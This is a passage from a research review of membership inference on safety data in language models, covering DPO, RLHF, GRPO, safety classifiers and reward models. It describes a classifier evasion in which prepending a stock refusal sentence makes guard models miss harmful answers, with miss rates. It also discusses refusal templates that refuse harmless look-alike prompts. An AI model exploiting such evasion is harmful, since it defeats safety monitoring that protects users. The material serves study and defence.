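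The score closely follows the way DPO trains. The DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_{\text{chosen}})-\beta\log\rho(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where β controls how strongly the gap between the two ratios counts. Each training step on the pair therefore widens the gap that PREMIA measures. The main alternative is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. With PPO, the pairs train a separate reward model. The language model then writes its own answers and receives only the reward model's scores, so it never trains on the text of the pair.

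Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on questions from Stack Exchange, where people had voted for the better answer, and on film reviews from IMDB, where the more positive text was preferred. The table gives AUCs for Mistral-7B.

| Data | Tested on | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Chosen answer | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange | Rejected answer | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange | Whole pair | 0.93 | 0.52 |
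| IMDB | Chosen answer | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | Rejected answer | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IMDB | Whole pair | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange data, DPO left a strong trace and PPO almost none. The models used LoRA, which left much weaker traces than full fine-tuning in Ilić and colleagues' experiments, so LoRA does not always conceal preference data. Detection also worked without an exact copy of the earlier model. When Feng and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-7B as the reference for OpenLLaMA-3B, the AUC for whole pairs fell only from 0.93 to 0.86.

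The members and non-members came from separate parts of each dataset, and differences between those parts could have raised the AUC. The PPO results make this less likely, because the same score did little better than guessing on the same texts.

Feng and colleagues attribute the weak IMDB results to the ease of the task. After a fifth of a pass through the data, Mistral-7B could already pick the preferred text more than 90% of the time, so learning individual pairs would have helped little. Many safety pairs may be just as easy. A safety-tuned model will usually prefer a refusal to burglary instructions even before it is trained on the pair. Pairs that call for finer judgement, such as how much to say about medication doses, would probably leave a stronger trace, but the experiments included neither kind of safety pair.

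Although OLMo 2's training included DPO, the attacks in OLMo-Detect did no better than guessing on its preference data. These attacks test one text at a time and do not use an earlier version of the model. PREMIA would be a better test of the DPO stage, and an auditor could run it on OLMo 2 if suitable preference pairs left out of training were available.

### How memorised code fared in later training

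A model usually goes through several of these stages in turn, so later training can weaken the traces left by earlier training. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this problem. Pappu and colleagues tested what a small Gemini model memorised at each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with fine-tuning, then trains a reward model on human preferences, and finally uses that model's scores for reinforcement learning.

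The data consisted of 6,554 short Python programs that used a made-up code library, which could not have been in the model's pretraining data. Some contained invented file paths with people's names, as a stand-in for private information. The researchers gave the model a program with a part removed and asked it to fill in the gap. They counted the part as memorised if the model's version was within a 10% edit distance of the original and a control model's version was not.

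| How the model learned from the data | Lines of code memorised | File paths memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on the data | 0.9% | 0% |
| Preference optimisation without a reward model | 18.2% | 0.6% |

The last row used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, on a different model, Gemma 2B, so it isn't an exact comparison. The result is consistent with PREMIA's finding that direct preference training can leave much stronger traces of its data than training through a reward model, though the very low figure for file paths shows that this doesn't always happen.

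The control models were not trained on any of the made-up programs, so comparing against them, like comparing against a pretrained model, can't separate memory of one program from familiarity with the whole set. The 17.6% therefore probably includes some lines that the model completed from familiarity with the library's style.

Pappu and colleagues tested whether memorised text survives reinforcement learning. They took 319 lines that the model had memorised during fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning on other data. Slightly under half of the lines (43% to 47%) were still memorised afterwards, although they describe this as a majority.

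The share of file paths that the model reproduced after reinforcement learning depended on the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point during that training. The model reproduced 54.8% of the paths before reinforcement learning and the same share afterwards with a strong penalty. With a medium penalty it reproduced 46.8%, and with a weak one 12.6%. A model could similarly retain or lose the exact wording of a refusal it learned in fine-tuning, depending on the strength of the penalty, which outsiders seldom know. Even if the model no longer reproduced the wording, an unusually low loss on that text could still reveal that it was in the training data.

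Pappu and colleagues also tested for memorisation of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, using the larger Gemini Pro. A reward model trained on a sample of these conversations passed very little of their text to the model trained with it. This is the study's only result on data collected partly for safety, and it covers only memorisation through a reward model.

### Why reinforcement learning has no answer to test

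The tests described so far compute the probability of a known text. In reinforcement learning there is no known answer to score, because the model generates new answers each time a prompt is used in training, and usually only the developer has a record of them.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. Each answer *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*, which the method converts into an advantage:

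$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In the earlier example of a prompt about secretly reading a partner's messages, a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one 0. If three out of four answers are safe, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and the unsafe one has an advantage of −1.73. If all four answers are safe, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round, even though the prompt is in the training data.

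The prompts used in reinforcement learning are fixed texts, and models sometimes reproduce them. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematics problems with PPO, and found some of the training questions word for word. They also compared the probability of each question before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions had become more likely, with some probabilities rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

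This is surprising, because the training never rewards the model for writing the question. Barbero and colleagues suggest an explanation that would also apply to masked prompts in fine-tuning. A training step changes the parameters θ so as to make the answer *A* more likely, given the question *Q*. The effect on the question's own probability is approximately

$$\log p(Q;\theta')\approx\log p(Q;\theta)+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p(A\mid Q;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p(Q;\theta)$$

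where η is the size of the step. The two gradients are the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the answer or the question more likely. If they point partly the same way, their product is positive and the question becomes more likely too. Answers that repeat much of the question might well have this effect, and refusals often restate the request. Barbero and colleagues present the explanation as speculation.

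The comparison included no questions from outside the training set. Those questions may also have become more likely, so the rise in probability is not yet evidence of membership. Pappu and colleagues found that their model could complete fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts, even after 70 passes through the data, so models can reproduce these prompts but may do so only rarely.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems

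*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It uses 128 competition mathematics problems, 64 as members and 64 as non-members. The starting model, Qwen2-7B, solved each problem in some attempts but not in others, so reinforcement learning could still improve its performance.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on written solutions to 64 member problems. They trained another copy with GRPO on 640 problems, including the same 64. The GRPO reward depended on the correct final answer, with a small bonus for the right format, and not on the written solution. They matched how often each copy was trained on the member problems, then tested whether loss on the written solutions could identify those problems.

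| Times the model met each member | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.661 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.908 | 0.494 |

Fine-tuning left a strong trace after two passes, while reinforcement learning left none that the loss test could detect. The 64 members did influence the model trained with reinforcement learning, because for 59 of them it gave at least one answer with a non-zero advantage.

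By the end of training, reinforcement learning had also raised the average loss on the written solutions by 0.56 for members, presumably because training had shifted the model towards its own way of setting out an answer. The loss rose by almost the same amount for non-members, and the difference between the two groups was less than 0.01. Someone who looked only at members might have taken the change for a sign of membership. Barbero and colleagues' measurements lack this kind of non-member control, although Dai and colleagues tested solutions, not the wording of the questions.

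The model's success rate did differ between members and non-members after training. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem before and after training. The share of correct answers rose from 14.1% to 17.0% for members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% for non-members. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9 points. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only 64 problems, but the result suggests that testers should look at how the model answers a prompt.

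The 0.908 for fine-tuning also comes from favourable conditions, with a small set of problems and no later training. In the same study, Dai and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a released model that had gone through all three stages. They trained simple classifiers to detect membership from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The best AUCs were 0.55 for Aya instructions and 0.61 for WildChat conversations, which fits the weak results of other attacks on this model.

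### Comparing behaviour before and after training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, built a membership test called DIBA that is based on model behaviour. Verifiable rewards depend on something a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DIBA requires the finished model and the version from just before reinforcement learning. It samples answers to a prompt from each, usually four to eight, and compares the two models in two ways.

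DIBA first compares how often the model solves a prompt before and after training. A prompt that the model used to fail and now solves is more likely to have been in the training data.

It also measures how far the model's choice of words has moved. For each token in an answer from the finished model, let *r* be the probability that the earlier version gave to the token, divided by the probability that the finished model gives to it. The token contributes

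$$r-\log r-1$$

to the score. This is zero if the two models agree. If the finished model gives the token twice its earlier probability, *r* is 0.5 and the contribution is about 0.19. The average over all tokens and answers estimates the divergence between the two models on that prompt. Two related scores measure how much more confident the finished model is in its own answers.

A small classifier combines these measures. Liu and colleagues trained it on prompts from the same source that they already knew to be members or non-members. An outside auditor would seldom have such prompts. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics with GRPO or a variant called DAPO. DAPO leaves out prompts whose sampled answers all succeed or all fail. The table gives AUCs for all prompts and for three groups of prompts, each with its own classifier.

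| Prompts | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Always solved, before and after | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| All others | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Tests based on the probability of a text did much worse. None had an AUC above 0.65, even when Liu and colleagues applied them to the model's own answers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, DIBA found between 7% and 15% of members. A false-positive rate that low is hard to measure here, because 0.1% of the table's 508 prompts is less than one prompt.

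The results by group follow from how GRPO works, because a prompt that the model always solves has advantages of zero and so leaves almost no trace. Early in training, DIBA did little better than guessing. It improved as the gap grew between the model's success on training prompts and its success on new ones. Full runs lasted 60 passes through the data, whereas the members in Dai and colleagues' experiment appeared only twice, which may be why the difference in behaviour there was so small.

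Liu and colleagues found AUCs of around 0.7 on instruction-following and tool-use tasks, but did not test safety data. They caution that the method does not directly extend to training on subjective preferences. An auditor must be able to score answers roughly as the developer did, which is easy for arithmetic but harder for refusals, where the reward may come from a private safety classifier.

An auditor with a suitable classifier could measure the share of safe answers instead of the share of correct ones. Suppose a model answered a jailbreak prompt safely in two out of eight attempts before reinforcement learning and in all eight afterwards. That change would be a reason to suspect that the prompt was in the training data. If the model refused a plain request for help with a burglary every time, both before and after, the results would give no such evidence, even if the developer had trained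 on that request. The same would probably be true of many safety prompts, since fine-tuning usually teaches a model to refuse obviously harmful requests before reinforcement learning begins.

The improvement on the jailbreak could also have come from training on similar prompts. Liu and colleagues saw this with mathematics, where DIBA's false alarms tended to be fairly easy problems that the model had improved on without training on them. To estimate how often this happens with safety data, a developer would need to hold some prompts of each jailbreak type out of training and measure how much the model's answers to them improve.

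## Classifiers and reward models trained on safety judgements

Safety classifiers and reward models are simpler to test for membership than chat models. A classifier gives a probability to each of a few labels, and a reward model gives each answer a single score, so a tester can compare these numbers directly between models trained on an example and models that were not. A chat model can word a refusal in many ways, so the tester has to decide which answer to measure.

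### Boundary-targeted membership inference

Hughes and colleagues consider a tester who has a labelled conversation and wants to know whether a company's safety classifier was trained on it. The tester can submit the conversation to the classifier and see the probability of each label. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with 12 billion to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

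| What the classifier reads | Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 2,000 |
| Long dialogues | X-Guard-Train (jailbreak attempts) | WildChat | 2,000 |
| Several conversations by one user | Emotional-support dialogues and therapy transcripts | WildChat | 800 |
| All of these | All of the above | All of the above | 5,000 |

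The attack has four steps:

1. Train the target on one part of the data and a reference classifier, with identical settings, on a separate part.
2. Train a third classifier, used only for selection, on data that neither of the others has seen.
3. For each label, keep the 20 candidates whose correct label gets the lowest probability from the selection classifier. Do this separately for members, which come from the target's training data, and for non-members.
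4. Score each remaining candidate *x* with label *y* by comparing the target with the reference:

$$s(x,y)=\log p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{reference}}(y\mid x)$$

The score is a simplified form of LiRA. It uses one reference model and doesn't estimate how much the probabilities vary between training runs.

The selection step is new. Any competent classifier labels an easy message correctly, so the target's confidence is weak evidence about its training data. If a message is ambiguous, there is no particular reason to expect a classifier that never trained on it to be confident in the label that an annotator happened to choose. Hughes and colleagues argue that high confidence on such a message probably comes from memorisation. The invented examples below all have the label "unsafe", and the middle columns give the probability of that label.

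| Message | Target | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of distress, target trained on it | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Ambiguous remark, target trained on it | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.14 |
| Ambiguous remark, neither trained on it | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ambiguous remark, reference trained on it | 0.10 | 0.85 | −2.14 |

Selection raised the AUC in all the main experiments. With LoRA, the gain was 0.12 to 0.16 for safe examples and 0.04 to 0.08 for unsafe ones. With full fine-tuning, the gain was 0.02 to 0.13 for safe examples and 0.08 to 0.18 for unsafe ones. Harm categories that call for subjective judgement tended to leak more. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the AUC reached 0.74 for hate speech, while financial crime, drug abuse and privacy violations fell between 0.55 and 0.69.

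In its best-known result, the attack found 19% of the distress conversations at a 5% false-positive rate. Hughes and colleagues describe this as 3.5 times as many as standard attacks find, which implies that the standard attacks found about 5.4%, hardly more than the 5% that guessing would find.

It is also unclear how much of the 19% comes from selection. The closest figure in the detailed results is 18.9%, from an attack without selection on the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Other attacks without selection, which compared the target with the reference, found between 33% and 49% of all members at the same false-positive rate on fully fine-tuned classifiers that judge single prompts.

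A further experiment gives clearer evidence for selection. Hughes and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish posts in a Reddit forum about depression from posts in other mental-health forums. The comparison with a reference had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 on two model sizes without selection, and 0.87 on both with it.

### What selecting hard cases measures

Selecting hard cases could not have created this difference by itself. The selection classifier was trained on neither the members nor the non-members, and the same rule was used to select hard cases from both groups. If the target and the reference had learned nothing specific to their own training examples, the selected members and non-members would have had similar scores.

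Hard cases are also worth examining separately because an average can hide the exposure of a few people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) points out that a developer can improve the average by adding examples that are easy to protect, without making the most exposed people any safer. Leemann et al. (2024), in *Is My Data Safe?*, found that testers can efficiently predict which examples are vulnerable, so they can choose targets in advance.

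But an AUC on selected examples measures how well the attack works on only part of the training set. In the depression experiment, selection left 40 of the 2,000 members. On the larger model, at a 5% false-positive rate, the attack found 15 of those 40 posts (37.5%). Without selection, it found 330 of the 2,000 (16.5%). With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 88% of the flagged posts would be members with selection and 77% without it. Selection therefore gives a tester fewer but somewhat more reliable identifications. The figures with selection are also rough, because 5% of 40 non-members is only two posts.

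The name "boundary-targeted" is also slightly misleading. A classifier with two labels is least certain when it gives each a probability of 0.5, but the attack keeps the candidates whose correct label has the lowest probability. If that probability is, for example, 0.02, the selection classifier is confident of the wrong label. Many of these examples may be unusual or mislabelled rather than ambiguous. They resemble the rare examples in Feldman's theory, which a model can fit only by memorising them.

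A more serious problem is that Hughes and colleagues took their non-members from the reference classifier's own training data. The reference is therefore unusually confident on non-members, which pushes their scores below zero, as the last row of the invented table shows. A non-member that neither classifier had seen would score about zero. The test thus adds the reference's memorisation to the target's, so a target that had memorised nothing would still appear to leak. The distortion is probably largest for hard examples, where memorisation changes the probabilities most, so it may explain part of the gain from selection.

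If the two classifiers memorise equally and the spread of scores stays the same, removing this effect would halve the distance between members and non-members, and an AUC of 0.87 would fall to about 0.71. This calculation is only illustrative. The proper test would be easy to run, because the study had already set aside examples that neither classifier trained on, and these could serve as the non-members.

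The simple loss test doesn't use a reference, so it avoids the problem. On fully fine-tuned classifiers of single prompts, its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.70, which is good evidence that these classifiers leak membership. With LoRA, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52. This doesn't rule out a leak, because the test doesn't correct for how difficult each example is, but the evidence for one depends on the flawed comparison.

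Even with better non-members, high confidence on one hard example would not prove that the target model had memorised it. The model may have trained on a similar message, or random variation in training may have raised its confidence in that label. Comparing it with a single reference model can't rule out either possibility.

Outside testers also have difficulty obtaining a reference. Hughes and colleagues suggest using public safety classifiers, but all their experiments used a reference trained on closely matched data. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* reports that the leading attacks fail when auditors cannot legally or ethically hold representative examples of the harmful content they are looking for. Hughes and colleagues also note that their training sets were small, that their longer conversations were synthetic, and that they tested no deployed commercial system. A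 deployed system may reveal only whether it blocked a message, without giving probabilities.

### Noise and other defences

Hughes and colleagues first considered removing vulnerable examples before training. They compared the embeddings of hard examples with those of other examples and found no significant difference, so a content-based filter would probably miss the hard examples.

Their main defence adds random noise to each of the classifier's logits, the raw label scores that it converts into probabilities. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with a scale σ that sets the amount. With σ at 0.1 or below, the attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. With σ at 0.5, the AUC for the smallest Llama fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The defence requires no retraining, but the right amount of noise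 differs from model to model.

A tester might average out the noise by submitting the same conversation many times. With σ at 0.5, the noise in the difference between the two logits has a standard deviation of 1. If the system drew fresh noise each time, averaging 100 replies would reduce that to 0.1. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit repeated queries or always add the same noise to the same text, and even then a tester could make small changes to the wording.

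How a developer enlarges a small dataset also affects membership inference. Companies often have few real conversations about distress and may repeat them during training. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their examples four times, the AUC on hard cases rose by an average of 0.14 and reached 0.955 in one set-up, while the AUC on other examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. Using paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered the AUC on hard cases to 0.08 to 0.10 below its original level, and the classifier was more accurate than one trained without the extra data.

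### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used many training runs to measure counterfactual memorisation directly. They studied two collections of conversations in which people compared chatbot answers. PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs from roughly 1,400 people, with answers from 21 models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs, with all answers from one model.

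For each collection, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. A reward model's scores for the two answers in a pair give a probability that the chosen answer is better. They compared the average probability between the models trained on the pair and those that were not.

The study held out whole users rather than single pairs, so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from their other conversations. The result therefore includes what a model learned from everything that person contributed.

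Most pairs had high probabilities in both groups, and strong memorisation was rare. To find out which pairs the models had memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled each answer with 84 features, such as its length, its tone and whether it complied with the request. They then trained a small network to predict the results from the differences between the two answers, and used SHAP, a standard method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

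The table shows some of the results for PRISM. Each number measures how the prediction changes as a feature becomes more typical of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. The numbers are useful for comparing features, but they are not percentage points.

| Feature of the chosen answer | Pairs that differ | Models trained on the pair | Models not trained on it | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
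| Full compliance | 35.2% | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Partial compliance | 23.2% | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 |
| Disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Comment on the conversation itself | 11.9% | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Refusal | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

The reward models usually predicted people's preference for an answer that complied, even when they hadn't trained on the pair. They did worse when people preferred a refusal or a disclaimer, especially on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise naturally to answers that comply but have to memorise refusals.

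The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Only 1.7% of the PRISM pairs, fewer than a thousand, differ in whether an answer refuses. Outright refusal is only weakly linked to memorisation, while disclaimers and comments, which often accompany refusals, are linked to it much more strongly. In Community Alignment, about 0.01% of pairs differ in refusal, which is too few to test the idea.

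PRISM is also not a safety dataset. Participants could talk about anything, and they usually preferred an answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score compliance highly and has to treat preferred refusals as exceptions. In a dataset of harmful requests, where refusals are usually preferred, the exceptions might instead be the preferred answers that comply.

Other findings fit this explanation. The reward models favoured longer answers and memorised cases where people chose the shorter one. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each answer. The models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots and memorised the pairs in which someone preferred a weaker chatbot's answer. They also memorised many easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer, although Verhoeven and colleagues argue that memorisation would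 be more useful for close decisions.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, though a shorter run with 3 billion gave closely matching results. An average over five held-out runs can be far off for any single pair. The links between features and memorisation are associations, so they don't show that a refusal caused a pair to be memorised. Training also lasted three epochs, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one, so the models probably memorised more than a normal reward model would.

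### Refusal phrases as a sign of harmlessness

Safety classifiers can learn the opposite association. Many of them read a prompt and a chatbot's answer and decide whether the answer is harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets used to train such classifiers. WildGuardMix has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals. None of these refusals is labelled harmful. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

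This imbalance probably comes from how developers make the data. They tend to get safe answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training, so almost no answers contain both a refusal and harmful material. A classifier can do well on this data by treating any refusal phrase as evidence that an answer is harmless.

To test for this shortcut, Feng, Zang and colleagues added each of three stock refusal sentences, one at a time, to 282 harmful answers. They counted an answer if at least one of the sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals. The table gives the results for sentences placed at the start of the answer, as shares of all 282 answers.

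| Classifier | Training data | Caught originally | Missed after a refusal sentence | Missed after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

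WildGuard missed more than half of the harmful answers it had previously caught. The two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to other added sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that refuse directly, explain the harm, offer other help or change the subject. With that variety, a classifier can recognise fewer of the safe answers by a refusal phrase alone.

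The pattern fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the data caused it, because the classifiers also differ in their base models and training methods. A direct test would be to train the same classifier on two versions of WildGuardMix, one with harmful answers that contain refusals and one without them. Four classifiers from the LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard families, whose training data is not public, also showed the shortcut to varying degrees. Smaller models were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family.

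The shortcut is at least partly separate from the ability to recognise a refusal. Some classifiers also label whether an answer is a refusal, and their harm label often changed while their refusal label stayed the same. Feng, Zang and colleagues identified a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut and switched them off in seven classifiers. The average share of harmful answers missed after a refusal sentence fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

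A membership test would probably not reveal this shortcut, because the classifier learns it from thousands of training examples. Each example's counterfactual memorisation could be close to zero even though the classifier has learned only a crude rule based on wording.

### When the model writes text

A classifier outputs only a label, but a chat model can refuse a request in many ways, and the answer in its training data is just one of them. A tester who measures the probability of that answer learns mostly about its wording. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token refusal a probability of 0.80. The chance of writing exactly that refusal is about 1 in 70,000. If training raises each probability to 0.85, that refusal becomes about 20 times as likely, but the model might refuse the request just as often as before.

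The tester could instead sample many answers and record how often the model refuses, which again gives a single number to compare between models trained with and without the example. But the answers are often judged by a safety classifier. If the classifier has learned the refusal shortcut, it may count an answer as safe because it opens with a refusal, even when the model then helps anyway. A training example that taught the model only the opening phrase would then appear to have taught it to avoid harm.

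Selecting hard cases could still be useful. For a chat model, a hard case would be a harmful prompt that similar models usually answer if they have not trained on it. Refusing that prompt is better evidence of membership than refusing one that almost any safety-trained model would refuse. Finding such prompts requires comparison models with similar safety training and a judge that can recognise partial help, which a binary "safe" or "unsafe" label would miss.

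## Memorised refusals, refusal templates and harm avoidance

A model's refusal of a hard prompt may be good evidence that the prompt was in its training data, but it doesn't show what the model learned from that prompt. Three explanations fit the same refusal, and they differ only in how the model would respond to other prompts.

### Three explanations and their predictions

A memorised refusal depends on the prompt, or a near copy of it, having been in the training data. If the developer removed the prompt and its near copies and retrained the model, the model would usually stop refusing that prompt. This is counterfactual memorisation measured by refusal, except that the near copies are removed along with the prompt.

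A refusal template is a stock refusal triggered by surface features that many prompts share, such as a word, a topic or the layout of a jailbreak. Removing one training example makes little difference, because many others teach the same association. The model stops refusing a harmful request if someone rewords it to avoid the feature, even if the new version is just as harmful. The model also refuses harmless requests that have the feature.

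Generalised harm avoidance is safe behaviour triggered by the harm in a request. It persists when the request is reworded, extends to kinds of harm that were absent from the safety data, and stops when the harm is removed. It includes responses other than refusal, such as directing someone to a helpline.

Let *R*(*s*, *h*) be the share of answers in which a model refuses a request with surface features *s*, where *h* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. With a template, only the surface matters:

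$$R(s,1)\approx R(s,0)$$

With harm avoidance by refusal, only the harm matters, so for any two surfaces *s* and *s′*

$$R(s,1)\approx R(s',1)\approx 1,\qquad R(s,0)\approx 0$$

No pair of prompts perfectly separates memorised refusals from harm avoidance, because making a request harmless requires changing some of its words. Testers therefore use pairs whose wording differs as little as possible.

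The table shows how the definitions apply to five invented prompts if the safety data covers burglary but not bullying, the template's trigger is the word "lock", and the model would otherwise answer every prompt.

| Prompt | Memorised refusal | Refusal template | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt: "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" | Refuses | Refuses | Responds safely |
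| Paraphrase: "What's the trick to opening next door's lock without a key?" | Refuses only if the wording is close enough | Refuses, because the trigger is still there | Responds safely |
| New prompt of the same kind: "How do I force the lock on a stranger's shed?" | Answers | Refuses | Responds safely |
| Kind of harm absent from the data: "Write a rumour that will turn the class against Mia" | Answers | Answers, unless the trigger appears | Responds safely |
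| Harmless look-alike: "How do I pick a new lock for my front door?" | Usually answers | Refuses | Answers |

A model that has memorised a refusal usually answers a similarly worded question, but it may sometimes refuse because the question shares most of its words with the training prompt. Memorising one example may affect how the model responds to near copies, whether or not they are harmful.

A memorised refusal, a refusal template and harm avoidance all predict a refusal or another safe response to the training prompt, so testing that prompt alone cannot distinguish them. A new prompt of the same kind can rule out a memorised refusal but not a template, because a template also carries over to prompts the model has never seen. A model could therefore refuse every held-out burglary request without having learned anything about harm. Classifying refusals as either memorised or generalised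 misses this difference, since templates and harm avoidance both generalise.

Only the last two rows distinguish a template from harm avoidance. A tester needs both, because a model that refuses everything passes the bullying test and a model that answers everything passes the look-alike test. The labels apply to individual refusals rather than whole models. One model could refuse burglary requests because of a template, weapons requests because it recognises the harm, and one odd prompt because it memorised the refusal.

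### Fixed refusals and unrelated sentences

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning a stock refusal differs from learning any other fixed sentence. They first measured how uniform refusals are by giving two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and tallying the first five words of each answer. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

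They then fine-tuned models on harmful instructions mixed with harmless ones, using three versions of the answers to the harmful instructions. In the first, every answer was the same refusal. In the second, every answer was the same fluent sentence, unrelated to the request. In the third, each answer was a natural safe response written for that prompt. During training, they compared the models' answers with these targets using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order and reaches 1 when they are identical.

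The models learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast. Both reached near-perfect overlap within roughly 100 training steps, on held-out harmful prompts as well as training prompts. Overlap for the prompt-specific answers stayed much lower.

The models also gave the sentence in response to held-out prompts, so these were not memorised refusals. But this kind of generalisation is weak evidence that a model has learned why it should refuse harmful prompts, because an irrelevant sentence, which requires no such understanding, carried over to new prompts just as well as the refusal did.

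The low overlap for prompt-specific answers is weaker evidence. A model could learn to explain perfectly why a request is dangerous and still seldom match the reference wording, because many good explanations are possible. The experiment also doesn't identify what triggered the fixed sentence, because it measured overlap only on harmful prompts. The models may have been detecting harm, or words typical of the harmful prompts, or they may have given the fixed sentence to harmless prompts too.

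Gradients give some idea of how training on each kind of answer changes a model. Zhang and colleagues paired four harmful prompts with different answers and calculated how training on them would change the last layer of Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how closely the direction of each change matches that for the fixed refusal, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated.

| Answer paired with the prompts | Size of gradient | Loss | Similarity to fixed refusal |
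|---|---|---|---|
| The same short refusal each time | 58.6 | 6.74 | 1 |
| The same arbitrary string each time | 54.4 | 7.09 | 0.30 |
| The same refusal and explanation each time | 26.2 | 4.30 | 0.23 |
| A natural answer to each prompt | 7.3 | 1.23 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 means that the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with about 29% for a natural answer. Unlikely text tends to produce large gradients, which probably explains much of the difference in gradient size. The gradients' directions are more informative. Those of the fixed refusal and the arbitrary string partly align, while those of the natural answers are unrelated to them. Zhang and colleagues treat these figures as local evidence only, since they cannot separate the effects of an answer's length, its relevance to the prompt and its probability under the original model.

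### How long the refusals last

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models learn fixed refusals easily but also forget them easily. To test this, they trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on 10,000 harmless ones. They compared three kinds of answers to the harmful instructions: refusals picked at random from a stock list, a chat model's ordinary answers, and answers from their own method, NEST, which analyse why the request is harmful and respond accordingly. The table shows the share of harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after the second round of training.

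| Answers in the safety data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
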